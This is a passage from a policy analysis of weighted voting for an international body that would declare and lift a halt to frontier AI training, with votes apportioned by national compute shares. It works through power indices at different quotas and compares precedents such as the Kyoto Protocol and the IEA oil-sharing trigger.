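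Another method is to count training computation instead of chips. Poleg does this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using Epoch's database of notable AI models. For each year, he adds up the estimated training computation of the models published and assigns it to the developers' countries, splitting it equally when a model has developers from several countries. The United States and China now account for nearly all of the total.

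This method covers only models whose training compute has been estimated, and Epoch has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Most leading American developers keep their best models closed, while several leading Chinese developers release theirs openly, so the count probably understates the American share. A yearly total can also change sharply when one developer releases an unusually large model. Developers who wanted to protect their country's votes would have a new reason to exaggerate the compute they used.

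Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a rough estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If no other country trained frontier models, the United States would have 94% of the total and China 6%. If other countries had 5% between them, the American share would be about 89%. Allocating votes by training compute would therefore give the United States a larger share than the 72% count does.

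### Smuggled, rented and stored chips

American export controls have given Chinese buyers and their suppliers a reason to hide chips. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's (90% range about 1.5% to 8%).

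Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method starts from indictments and news reports of chips that suppliers diverted or could not account for, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving Supermicro employees and the other Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of that figure, and many of the allegations have yet to be proved in court. Epoch lowers the total to allow for false reports and failed deliveries, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, and gives about 700,000.

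The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about things nobody has observed. Other estimates overlap with Epoch's. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch's central figure of 466,000 by chip count. *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* (Fernholz) attributes an estimate of about two million chips to Epoch, which is more than four times that central figure and well above the top of Epoch's range.

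Later allegations could push the estimates up. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, an investigation by The Information alleges that a network including Megaspeed moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Epoch's database had listed 50,000 for Megaspeed. Reuters could not verify the claim, and Epoch's range already allows for substantial undetected smuggling, so the 240,000 should not simply be added to Epoch's estimate.

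Smuggled chips help explain why China has about 10% of compute by destination but only just over 5% by ownership, since the ownership count leaves them out. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's ownership share to about 8%, and adding the highest figure would raise it to about 13%. The count by destination may already include some smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The missing servers would therefore be counted in China if the count used Chinese records, but in Malaysia if it used Malaysian ones.

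Correcting for smuggling would hardly change the American share, but it would matter much more to the smaller members. Most of the known routes run through Southeast Asia, so the correction would mainly move votes from Malaysia or Singapore to China. But China would have to admit to holding the chips before it could claim votes for them, and Chinese companies might prefer to keep their suppliers secret.

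Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American export controls generally allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that China can now use 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about one million are in foreign data centres, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expects these figures to reach 8.8 million and 2.8 million in 2027. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the rented share at two-fifths of China's compute already, almost double the Institute for Progress's current proportion. If votes followed use rather than location, China would gain the votes attached to the chips it rents, mostly at the expense of the host countries.

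An American export rule of November 2026 may move these chips again. It requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and limits how much computing power companies may rent to Chinese customers. According to ChinaTalk, the rule may not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent chips there instead of in Malaysia. Under a territorial count, the United States would then gain votes from computing power that Chinese developers use.

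Some chips are not in any data centre. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so this stock equals 3% of all the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's larger total. Hong Kong is part of China but is a separate customs territory. The agreement would have to specify whether these chips count towards China's share, and whether any chips count before they are switched on.

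### Past and future shares

There is little evidence on national shares before 2022, because Epoch's series on imports and ownership both start that year. The cluster list suggests that computing power was more evenly spread before 2020. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal shares of the known AI clusters. Epoch attributes the change largely to the growth of the big technology companies, most of them American.

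Since then the American share has grown on most measures. The five large American companies' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while the share owned by Chinese companies fell. Europe's share fell from 6–7% in early 2025 to roughly 5%, according to Europe 2031.

The supply of new computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, so cumulative shares can change quickly. If that pace continued and the United States kept receiving 78% of new supply, its cumulative share would rise from 72% in June 2026 to about 74% by the end of that year and pass 75% during 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and American companies may not keep buying at that rate.

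Europe 2031 forecasts the opposite. It gives China about 15% in 2031, Europe about 5% and other countries about 11%, which leaves the United States a little under 70%. The forecast assumes that most announced projects go ahead and that growth in world capacity slows to about 1.25-fold a year by 2031. The paper also describes a scenario in which Europe builds much faster and reaches 15%, which would lower the American share by about nine points, to around 60%.

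The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which puts the American share below 70%. If Chinese chips remained as inefficient relative to others as they are now, measuring the same data centres in H100-equivalents would give the United States about 76% and China only about 7%. The forecast also counts European capacity by where data centres are located but Chinese capacity by who owns it. It assigns the remainder to the United States, so the American share includes any errors in the other estimates.

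A Chinese share of 15% may also prove too high. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China could make up some of the difference with imports, but these would depend on US permission or continued smuggling.

For the present, the count by destination is the most useful central case. It is recent, covers the whole world and includes China's own production, though it includes much more than the compute used for frontier training. The low and high figures below come from different counts, so only the central column adds up to 100%.

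| Member | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% (number of chips) | 72% (computing power by destination) | 94% (training compute, if only the US and China train frontier models) |
| China | 5% (chips owned, without smuggled ones) | 10% (computing power by destination) | 18% (number of chips) |
| All other countries | near 0% (training compute) | 18% (computing power by destination) | 21% (chips owned, including some American owners) |

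## Who holds which position at each required majority

The weights in the central example come from Epoch AI's count by destination, with 72% for the United States and 10% for China. Two blocs hold 9% each, an illustrative split of the remaining 18% that keeps the arithmetic short. Dividing the 18% differently changes some of the results.

Changing the quota affects power only when the quota passes the combined weight of some coalition. China and the two blocs together have 28%, so at a quota above one half they cannot pass a motion without the United States. The United States has 72% alone, 81% with one bloc, 82% with China, 90% with both blocs, 91% with China and one bloc, and 100% with all three. Whole-number quotas from 51% to 100% therefore fall into six ranges. The indices in the table are percentages for the United States, China and each bloc, in that order.

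| Quota | Smallest winning coalitions | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Winning coalitions out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–72% | US alone | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 8 |
| 73–81% | US and any one other | 70 / 10 / 10 | 75 / 8.3 / 8.3 | 7 |
| 82% | US and China; US and both blocs | 50 / 30 / 10 | 58.3 / 25 / 8.3 | 5 |
| 83–90% | US and any two others | 40 / 20 / 20 | 50 / 16.7 / 16.7 | 4 |
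| 91% | US, China and either bloc | 37.5 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 41.7 / 41.7 / 8.3 | 3 |
| 92–100% | all four | 25 / 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 / 25 | 1 |

At a two-thirds majority, the United States decides alone and the other three are dummies. At three-quarters or four-fifths, it needs any one of them as a partner. China's 10% then gives it no more power than a bloc's 9%, and the United States can choose whichever partner asks for the least. At 85% or 90%, the United States needs two partners, so China cannot stop a motion that the United States and both blocs support.

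China does better at 82%, where it can replace both blocs, and at 91%, where it has a veto. Both rows depend on China's one-point lead over each bloc and would disappear if the three smaller members had equal weights. The winning coalitions at 82% match those in Kurz's community association, so the indices are the same, even though the largest owner there has only 50% of the votes.

### Why a higher quota does not remove the veto

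Raising the quota from 72% to 92% cuts the American Banzhaf index from 100% to 25%, the same as every other bloc's. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives an extreme example of this effect. If a motion needs every vote, a member with all the votes but one has the same power as the member with the remaining vote.

But the United States can block every motion at every quota in the table. Its index falls because passing motions becomes harder for it and other members become more able to block them. Coleman measured these two abilities separately. A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without it. Its power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. In the central example, the American power to prevent action is 100% at every quota. Its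 power to initiate action is 100% at a quota of 72%, 78% at 73%, 33% at 83–90%, and 7% at 92%. China's power to prevent action is zero at 72%, 14% at 73%, 50% at 83–90%, and 100% from 91%.

Le Tensorer and Merlin, in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, find the same divergence in a much larger body. They model a climate agreement that weights each country by its share of greenhouse gas emissions in 1995, which gives the United States about 19%. Raising the quota from 55% to 65% lowers the US normalised Banzhaf index from 22.7% to 17.3%, but raises the country's power to prevent action from 90% to almost 100%. They conclude that a higher quota shares power more equally, but warn that it can let the largest emitters block an agreement. A government that looked only at the normalised index could wrongly conclude that a higher quota limits American blocking power.

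The last column of the table shows how often a motion would pass if every member voted by coin toss: half the time at a quota of 72%, a quarter of the time at 85%, and about 6% of the time under unanimity. High quotas might work better than this in practice, because members would presumably respond to the evidence.

Suppose instead that each member independently has an 80% chance of voting yes when the evidence for a trigger is strong, and a 20% chance when it is weak.

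| Quota | Motion passes on strong evidence | Motion passes on weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 51–72% | 80% | 20% |
| 73–81% | 79% | 10% |
| 82% | 74% | 5% |
| 83–90% | 72% | 2% |
| 91% | 61% | 1% |
| 92–100% | 41% | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, a quota of 85% prevents most unfounded halts and lowers the share of justified halts that pass by only eight percentage points, which is an argument for a quota in the 80s. But this argument assumes that the American government judges the evidence as the others do, although its companies would lose the most from a halt. If the American government votes no, the motion fails at every quota, however strong the evidence.

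### Dividing the rest of the world differently

Three results hold however the other countries divide their 18%. The American position still changes only at 72%, and the United States can pass a motion with only China's support at quotas up to 82%. China has a veto only above 90%, because the United States and all the other countries together hold 90%.

How the other countries' 18% is split matters a great deal for China at quotas between 83% and 90%. If those countries formed a single bloc, the United States and the bloc could pass any motion together, and neither could pass one without the other. China would be a dummy, since its 10% would bring the United States to only 82%.

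If the other countries instead voted as eighteen members with 1% each, China would gain power. At a quota of 85%, the United States would need either China and three small members, or thirteen small members without China. If every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, at least three of the eighteen almost always vote yes, but the chance of thirteen or more is less than 5%. China's vote would therefore usually decide whether a motion with American support passed.

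| How the other 18% votes, at a quota of 85% | Banzhaf: US | Banzhaf: China | Banzhaf: all others | Shapley–Shubik: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal blocs | 40% | 20% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Eighteen equal members | 43% | 39% | 18% | 22.4% |

With eighteen small members, the two indices give China very different values because the Banzhaf index treats evenly divided votes as by far the most common. If small countries tended to agree about AI risk, thirteen yes votes would be much less unusual and 39% would overstate China's power. Countries outside the United States and China would therefore have good reason to coordinate their votes at this quota, but they would gain nothing by doing so at a two-thirds quota.

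Having many small members can also increase American power. With the same eighteen members and a quota of 75%, the United States would need China or any three of the others. Its weight would still be 72%, but its Shapley–Shubik index would be about 86%, compared with 75% with two blocs. Gafni and colleagues note that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed in 1954 that one large member among many small ones can have more power than its share of the votes.

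### The edge at 85%

Negotiators who wanted to stop the United States from deciding alone might choose 85%, the majority that the IMF requires for some of its most important decisions. If China held exactly 15% of the votes, it would have a veto under a rule requiring "more than 85%" but not under one requiring "at least 85%".

Suppose the United States has 75% of the votes, China 15% and all the others 10%. These are roughly the performance-weighted shares in Epoch AI's list of AI clusters for May 2025. The United States and the smaller members together have 85%. They can pass a motion against Chinese opposition if it needs at least 85%, but China has a veto if it needs more than 85%. The United States and China together have 90%, which is enough under either rule, so every smaller member is a dummy when more than 85% is needed.

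If the smaller members vote as one bloc, changing "at least" to "more than" lowers their Banzhaf index from 20% to zero and raises China's from 20% to 50%. If they vote separately, the change matters less. With five members of 2% each, China's index rises only from about 45% to 50%, because even under "at least" the United States needs all five to outvote China. The "at least" wording therefore protects small members much better if they can vote together.

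This result also depends on China having exactly 15%. It would have a veto under both wordings with 15.1%, and under neither with 14.9%. If the count covered every AI chip sold by the end of 2025, a tenth of a percentage point would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than thirty times that number. The cluster figures, which the Federal Reserve treats as lower bounds for China, are no more exact. Nobody could tell from such data whether China was above or below 15%. An agreement with an 85% quota would need rules for rounding the shares and for whether a disputed batch of chips counts before an audit ends.

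China's share might again be 15%, as Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, with about 69% for the United States. Everyone except China would again have 85% together, so the stricter wording, "more than 85%", would give China a veto. The United States and China would have only 84% together and would still need some support from others, so smaller members would not necessarily be dummies.

### When the United States decides alone at 85%

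Other counts concentrate compute even more. Consider a body in which the United States has 85%, China 12%, and three other members 1% each.

| Quota | Smallest winning coalitions | US | China | Members with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–85% | US alone | dictator | dummy | dummies |
| 86% | US and any one other | veto | can matter | can matter |
| 87% | US and China; US and any two small members | veto | can matter | can matter |
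| 88% | US and China; US and all three small members | veto | can matter | can matter |
| 89–97% | US and China | veto | veto | dummies |
| 98% | US, China and any one small member | veto | veto | can matter |
| 99% | US, China and any two small members | veto | veto | can matter |
| 100% | all five | veto | veto | veto |

A requirement of at least 85% leaves the United States as dictator, although it may look like a strong protection for minorities. If the requirement is more than 85%, the United States needs a partner, but a member with 1% of the votes is enough. Between 89% and 97%, the small members lose all influence again, this time because the United States and China can settle every motion between them, so a small country should prefer a requirement of 86% to one of 95%.

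No published count gives exactly these shares. The closest is probably a count of training computation such as Poleg's, in which the United States and China have nearly all of it. The Institute for Progress's estimate would be even more lopsided. A count limited to frontier developers' chips might also give similar shares, because the leading developers are mostly American. It would leave out most AI chips for now, though Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

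The next table shows the results of the same tests for the main counts. Its last column gives the quotas at which the United States and China each have a veto and can together pass a motion, which makes every other member a dummy. "None" means that no quota has this effect.

| Count | US / China / others | US decides alone up to | China has a veto above | US and China need nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
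| Number of chips | 66 / 18 / 16 | 66% | 82% | above 82%, up to 84% |
| Computing power by destination | 72 / 10 / 18 | 72% | 90% | none |
| Computing power by owner | 74 / 5 / 21 | 74% | 95% | none |
| Performance of known clusters | 75 / 15 / 10 | 75% | 85% | above 85%, up to 90% |
| Concentrated example | 85 / 12 / 3 | 85% | 88% | above 88%, up to 97% |
| Training compute, if others have 5% | 89 / 6 / 5 | 89% | 94% | above 94%, up to 95% |

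The figure of 74% by owner, which rests on Epoch AI's data, is a minimum because it leaves out smaller American cloud companies.

At a two-thirds quota, the United States decides alone under every count except the number of chips, where it falls short by less than one percentage point. Any partner with 0.7% of the votes could close that gap. The choice of unit therefore hardly weakens the American position at that quota, but it matters much more to China. When a decision needs at least 85% of the votes, China has a veto if votes follow the number of chips, is exactly at the threshold for one if they follow the performance of known clusters, and has none under the other counts. If votes follow ownership, China has a veto only once the quota reaches about 95%.

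Growth could move the American threshold too. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new computing power, its cumulative share would pass 75% in 2027, as calculated earlier, and the country would then decide alone at a three-quarters majority. Its share would approach 78% but never exceed it, so the United States would still need a partner at a quota of 80%. This two-point margin is small compared with the differences between the counts.

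### When a country stays outside

The calculations so far assume that every country with frontier compute joins the trigger body. If one stays out, the agreement could rescale the remaining members' votes to total 100%. In the central example, if the United States stayed out, China would have 10 of the remaining 28 points, or 35.7%, and each bloc would have 32.1%.

| Membership | Weights | At two-thirds | At 75% | At 85% |
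|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | US 72%, China 10%, blocs 9% each | US alone | US and any one other | US and any two others |
| Without the US | China 35.7%, blocs 32.1% each | China and either bloc | all three | all three |
| Without China | US 80%, blocs 10% each | US alone | US alone | US and either bloc |
| Without one bloc | US 79.1%, China 11.0%, bloc 9.9% | US alone | US alone | US and either other |

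If the United States refused to take part, China would change from a dummy to a veto player at a two-thirds majority. The two blocs have only 64.3% together, but either can reach two-thirds with China. China would have this veto however the other countries divided their votes, because it has more than one-third of the total. At quotas of 68% and above, all three members in this example would have a veto. The body would also control only 28% of the compute it was meant to regulate, and an American company could continue training after a declaration.

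If China refused to join, the United States could decide alone at majorities of 75% and 80%. If the missing countries have a% of world compute, the American weight becomes 72/(100 − a). A small country that boycotts the body because it considers the weights unfair would therefore make them more unequal. The United States can decide alone at 75% once countries with 4% of compute stay out, and at 80% once countries with 10% do. At 85%, the missing share would have to be at least 15.3%, which could happen if China and a few others stayed out.

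Alternatively, the agreement could keep measuring the quota against all the world's compute, including compute in countries outside the body. An absence would then have the same effect as a no vote. Without the United States, the others would have at most 28%, so the American government could block every finding without joining. Without China, the United States and both blocs would have at most 90%. Motions could still pass under an 85% quota, but only if both blocs agreed.

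### The Kyoto Protocol's 55% condition

Governments used this second method to decide when the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty they adopted in 1997, would take effect. According to the text in the United Nations treaty records, at least 55 parties had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Each industrialised country's ratification therefore worked like a yes vote weighted by its emissions, and the emissions of those that never ratified still counted in the total.

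The official emissions table of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, lists the United States at 36.1%, Russia at 17.4%, Japan at 8.5%, Germany at 7.4% and Australia at 2.1%. Only a country with more than 45% could have stopped the treaty alone, so the United States had no veto; the other countries together had 63.9%.

After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries could lose at most 8.9 points and still bring the Kyoto treaty into force. Russia had almost twice that. *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (UN News, 2005) says that Russian ratification "became vital". The official figures confirm this and show that Japan narrowly missed having a veto too.

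| Countries that do not ratify | Highest total the rest can reach | Countries the rest cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none |
| United States | 63.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Russia, Japan and Germany |
| United States, Australia and Russia | 44.4% | the rest cannot reach 55% |

Australia did not ratify until December 2007, so Japan and Germany became necessary as well. Both ratified in 2002, Germany on the same day as the other members of the European Union. The EU's fifteen members at that time had 24.2% together, so they would have had a veto as a bloc once the United States withdrew. By 2004, only Russia could still bring the treaty into force without the United States.

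Russia used this position to bargain. Its emissions had fallen 32% since 1990, leaving it with unused emission rights to sell, but the American withdrawal removed the largest potential buyer. *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol* reports that Russia sought purchase guarantees from Europe and Japan in exchange for ratifying. When it ratified on 18 November 2004, the total rose from 44.4% to 61.8%, and the treaty took effect ninety days later.

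Wagner and Höhne (2001), in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*, used power indices to show that the United States had more voting power than its share of emissions and every other industrialised country had less than its share. Le Tensorer and Merlin put the American Banzhaf index at 50.8%, or 41.4% if the EU acted as one bloc. They used a later data set that gives the United States 35.0% of emissions, slightly less than the official table, partly because the later set includes Ukraine. Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin (2005), in *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?*, calculated that Russia and Japan gained power when the United States left.

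The American index is about 51% under the Kyoto rule and 40% in the central compute example at a quota of 85%, yet the United States had no veto over Kyoto and would have one over the trigger body. Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing normalised indices across different rules, and doing so here would mislead a government that mainly wants to know whether it can block a decision.

Kyoto also kept its weights fixed at 1990 levels, so Russia's weight stayed at 17.4% while its emissions fell. A trigger body could fix its weights in the same way to stop countries from building data centres to gain votes. But frontier compute changes much faster than emissions did, so weights from a base year could be badly out of date within two or three years.

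The Kyoto condition could be met despite the American refusal to ratify because the United States had only 36.1% of the emissions that counted. If a trigger agreement required ratification by countries with 55% of frontier compute, it could not enter into force without the United States, because all other countries together have 28%. Negotiators would have to set the threshold at 28% or below to let the agreement start without the United States. Even then, any threshold above 18% would require China to ratify.

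## What a veto does to declaring, overturning and lifting a halt

The calculations so far concern a motion to declare that AI has reached the trigger. An agreement could instead let a finding by the trigger body's technical staff start the halt, and have members vote only if they want to overturn it. The agreement also needs a procedure for lifting the halt. With 72% of the votes, the United States has a different kind of power under each procedure.

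If members must vote to declare a halt, the United States can block it at any quota above 28%, the combined share of the other members.

If a staff finding takes effect unless members overturn it, the American government can no longer block a halt by withholding its votes. If overturning the finding requires two-thirds of the votes, it can still do so alone, but if it requires 85%, it is 13 points short and needs two other members to vote with it.

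If members must vote to lift a halt, the United States can use its veto to prolong it, again at any quota above 28%. A government might want this because a halt to training need not affect models already in use. A country whose companies had the best existing models could keep its lead during the halt.

Alternatively, a staff finding that the danger has passed could end the halt unless members voted to extend it.

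| Procedure | US alone, at two-thirds | US alone, at 85% | Any two others, at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote to declare a halt | can start or block it | can block it | can block it |
| A finding starts a halt unless members overturn it | can uphold or overturn the finding | can uphold the finding | can uphold the finding |
| Members vote to lift a halt | can lift or prolong it | can prolong it | can prolong it |
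| A finding ends a halt unless members extend it | can end or extend it | can end it | can end it |

With an 85% threshold, the United States alone, or any two other members together, can block a vote and so secure the outcome that follows when it fails. Abstentions also favour that outcome. A government that abstained to avoid taking a public position would therefore help block a halt if members had to vote to declare one, but would help keep a halt in place if they had to vote to overturn it.

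Under any quota, the United States has enough votes to force a halt to continue, to force it to end, or to do either. Suppose a halt continues only if members with at least q of the votes support it. The United States cannot force the halt to continue if q is above 72%, and cannot force it to end if q is 28% or less, but no quota meets both conditions. Any other member with more than half the votes could also force at least one of the two outcomes. Negotiators who use these weights therefore have to choose which outcome the American government should be able to force alone.

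### Overturning by 85% and declaring by just over 15%

Suppose members need at least 85% of the votes to overturn a staff finding. The finding then stands if members with more than 15% of the votes support it or abstain. Once the staff have issued a finding, the rule has the same effect as a vote in which more than 15% can declare a halt. In general, requiring at least a share r of the votes to overturn a finding is equivalent to requiring more than 1 − r to declare a halt.

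Voting theorists call such a pair of rules duals, and a member's Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are the same under both. The American government's normalised Banzhaf index is therefore 40% whether a body needs 85% of the vote to declare a halt or to overturn one. But the American government can block every halt only under the first rule. Under the second, it cannot get a halt overturned if two other members want to keep it.

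A quota of just over 15% would make no sense for ordinary laws. Even with a 40% quota, one group could pass a law and a different group could repeal it. A trigger vote can avoid this because the only motion is that AI has reached the trigger. Two separate groups may each have enough votes to pass it, but they want the same outcome, and members who disagree cannot use the low quota to pass the opposite.

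Letting a minority declare a halt works only if lifting the halt is harder than declaring it. If members with at least a share q of the votes can declare a halt, the rest have at most 1 − q, so the quota for lifting it has to be above 1 − q. Otherwise the members who lost the first vote could reverse it immediately. The same condition stops a minority from declaring the halt again as soon as the others have lifted it. For example, if members with more than 15% of the votes can declare a halt, lifting it should need at least 85%. With a two-thirds quota for lifting, China and one bloc could declare a halt with 19%, and the United States could end it alone the next day.

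A low quota and a staff finding still differ in who can start a halt. A low quota lets a minority start one on weak evidence or for political reasons, but if only a staff finding can start a halt, that minority can only uphold what the staff have found. We can estimate the difference using the earlier voting model, with its independent 80% and 20% chances of a yes vote, if we also assume that the staff issue a finding in 90% of strong cases and 10% of weak ones.

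| Rule | Halt on strong evidence | Halt on weak evidence | Strong evidence, US always opposed | Weak evidence, US always opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members declare by 85% | 72% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Members declare by more than 15% | 98% | 28% | 90% | 10% |
| Finding, unless two-thirds overturn it | 72% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Finding, unless 85% overturn it | 88% | 3% | 81% | 1% |

On these assumptions, a finding that only 85% of the vote can overturn is by far the best rule. It produces a halt in most justified cases, even if the American government opposes every halt, and rarely produces an unjustified one. But this result depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the staff. If a misleading test result persuaded both the staff and the members, their errors would no longer be independent, and the rule would produce more false halts than the table shows.

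### The oil trigger of the International Energy Agency

Governments have combined a measured trigger, a staff finding and a weighted vote to stop the trigger. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, in force provisionally since November 1974, created the International Energy Agency and a system for sharing oil in a shortage. Under its rules as amended in 2022, if members together lose oil supplies equal to at least 7% of their normal consumption, every member must cut consumption by 7%. Members with more oil than their share must also supply the others. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A separate trigger covers a single country that loses more than 7%.

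The agency's Secretariat finds that such a loss has occurred or "can reasonably be expected to occur", so even this trigger involves some judgement. A committee of government representatives meets within 48 hours to check the data and reports within another 48 hours. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within the next 48 hours and then has 48 hours to stop the measures. If the Board does not stop them within these eight days, members must carry them out within the next fifteen days.

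Each of the 30 countries in the voting table has three general votes, and the countries share another 100 votes roughly by oil consumption. The United States has 42 consumption votes, which gives it 45 of the 190 total votes, or 23.7%. The Board needs 60% of all votes (114) and 68 general votes (23 countries) to stop measures for the whole group. Any eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force, however little oil they use. For measures that help a single country, 27 countries must agree to stop them, and consumption votes do not count.

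| Decision | Votes required |
|---|---|
| Start measures after a Secretariat finding | none; 114 votes and 23 countries can stop them |
| Start measures without a finding, at a member's request | 114 votes and half the general votes cast |
| Reverse an earlier decision to stop the measures | 114 votes and half the general votes cast |
| End measures after a finding that supplies have recovered | none; 114 votes and 23 countries can keep them |
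| End measures without such a finding | 114 votes and 23 countries |
| Take emergency measures outside the agreement | unanimity |

The Secretariat's finding starts or ends the measures unless a large majority disagrees, so no single government can block or prolong them. The Board can also act without a finding, which limits the harm that a timid Secretariat could do. Once members have used half of their required reserves, however, the Board can adopt further measures only if the same large majority votes for them. The finding therefore takes effect by default only for obligations whose size governments fixed in advance.

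The three general votes given to every country also prevent an American veto. If only consumption votes counted, the other members would have 58% of the total, just short of the 60% needed to start measures without a finding. With the general votes, they have 145 of the 190 votes, or about 76%.

A trigger body with 30 members could copy this formula, using compute in place of oil. The United States would then have 75 of the 190 votes. To stop a finding, it would need 39 more votes and the support of 22 other countries. If the staff issued no finding, the other members could barely start a halt without the United States, since they would have 115 votes and need 114. If the United States had 74% of compute, its share in the ownership count, the others would have only 113 votes and could not start a halt without it.

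The arrangement is easier to accept for oil than for AI. Any member might run short of oil, so all of them gain from the promise to share, and the United States would not bear most of the burden. Oil supplies are also easier to measure than AI abilities. A shortage ends when the oil returns, so the Secretariat can use the same figure to start and end the measures. An AI ability does not disappear after a developer has shown that it is possible, so the conditions for lifting a halt have to concern safety, which is much harder to measure.

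### Lifting a halt

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans training runs above 10^24 operations from the start, without waiting for a trigger. Its Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as members, makes new decisions by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. China would thus have the same veto as the United States, despite having about one-seventh as much compute.

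These vetoes mostly protect the ban, because it is already in force and either government can prevent the Council from relaxing the limits. A similar veto in a trigger body, which has to declare a halt, would have the opposite effect and protect continued training. The MIRI draft is therefore a poor precedent for giving members of a trigger body a veto.

The draft's vetoes can also weaken the ban. The head of the technical body can lower the limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The technical body can also pause a permitted training run that shows worrying capabilities, but the draft's wording apparently lets a Council member veto that order too. The American government could then let an American company's run continue, although Chinese inspectors could have refused to approve it before it began.

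Scher and colleagues argue for this design because it matches the existing distribution of power and lets a small council change the agreement quickly. They also argue against waiting for a dangerous ability to appear, because nobody can reliably predict when it will, and once a model has it, governments have to control the model's use as well as further training. This objection applies to every conditional halt, whatever the voting rule, and a fast procedure for declaring the halt addresses only part of it.

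Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments should decide when to relax such limits. None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties Finke examined, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, has specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave. Negotiators would therefore have few models for the rule that lifts a halt.

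Finke thinks a good condition should track the real risk and be easy to verify. These aims conflict, since a date is easy to verify but doesn't track risk, while progress in safety research is relevant but hard to judge. Conditions can also be manipulated. Companies would work to satisfy the wording whether or not their systems were safe, and if the agreement required a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause them. An expert council could judge the matter, but governments might disagree with it about which risks count and see its authority as a loss of sovereignty.

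Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The expiry date stops a government from prolonging the limits alone. But if votes followed compute shares and the quota were above 28%, the United States could end the limits by refusing to extend the agreement. Finke also suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions if agreement among all of them seemed too unlikely. That would remove most vetoes, but the United States would keep its veto if it were in the group and the group had to be unanimous.

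A condition for lifting a halt can also create a veto, even if it isn't a voting rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the limits might require a global AI project under international monitoring. Finke points out that if a particular state had to take part, that state would have considerable influence over how long the agreement lasted. A country with 1% of the compute could then prolong a halt that everyone else wanted to end.

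Finke thinks it may be possible to restrict dangerous capabilities directly, and that such restrictions would need no conditions for relaxing them. But a conditional halt triggered by a capability also stops training runs that might never produce that capability, so members would still need to decide when those runs could resume.

### Weights during a halt

If votes followed the compute that each country currently uses for frontier training, a successful halt would reduce every country's figure to zero, and no country could vote to lift it. Partial compliance would be worse, because if one country kept a single training run going while the others stopped, it would have 100% of the votes. The same would happen if the agreement allowed one country to continue a small run for safety research.

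The agreement therefore has to count chips that can train frontier models, or fix the weights before the halt starts. Counting capacity avoids the collapse, but countries could still gain votes by buying chips during the halt. Suppose American capacity stayed the same while all other countries' capacity grew.

| Other countries' capacity | Updated US share | US power if lifting needs two-thirds | US power if lifting needs 85% |
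|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 72% | can lift or prolong alone | can prolong alone |
| 1.3 times as large | 66.4% | can prolong alone | can prolong alone |
| 5.2 times as large | 33.1% | neither | can prolong alone |
| 15 times as large | 14.6% | neither | neither |

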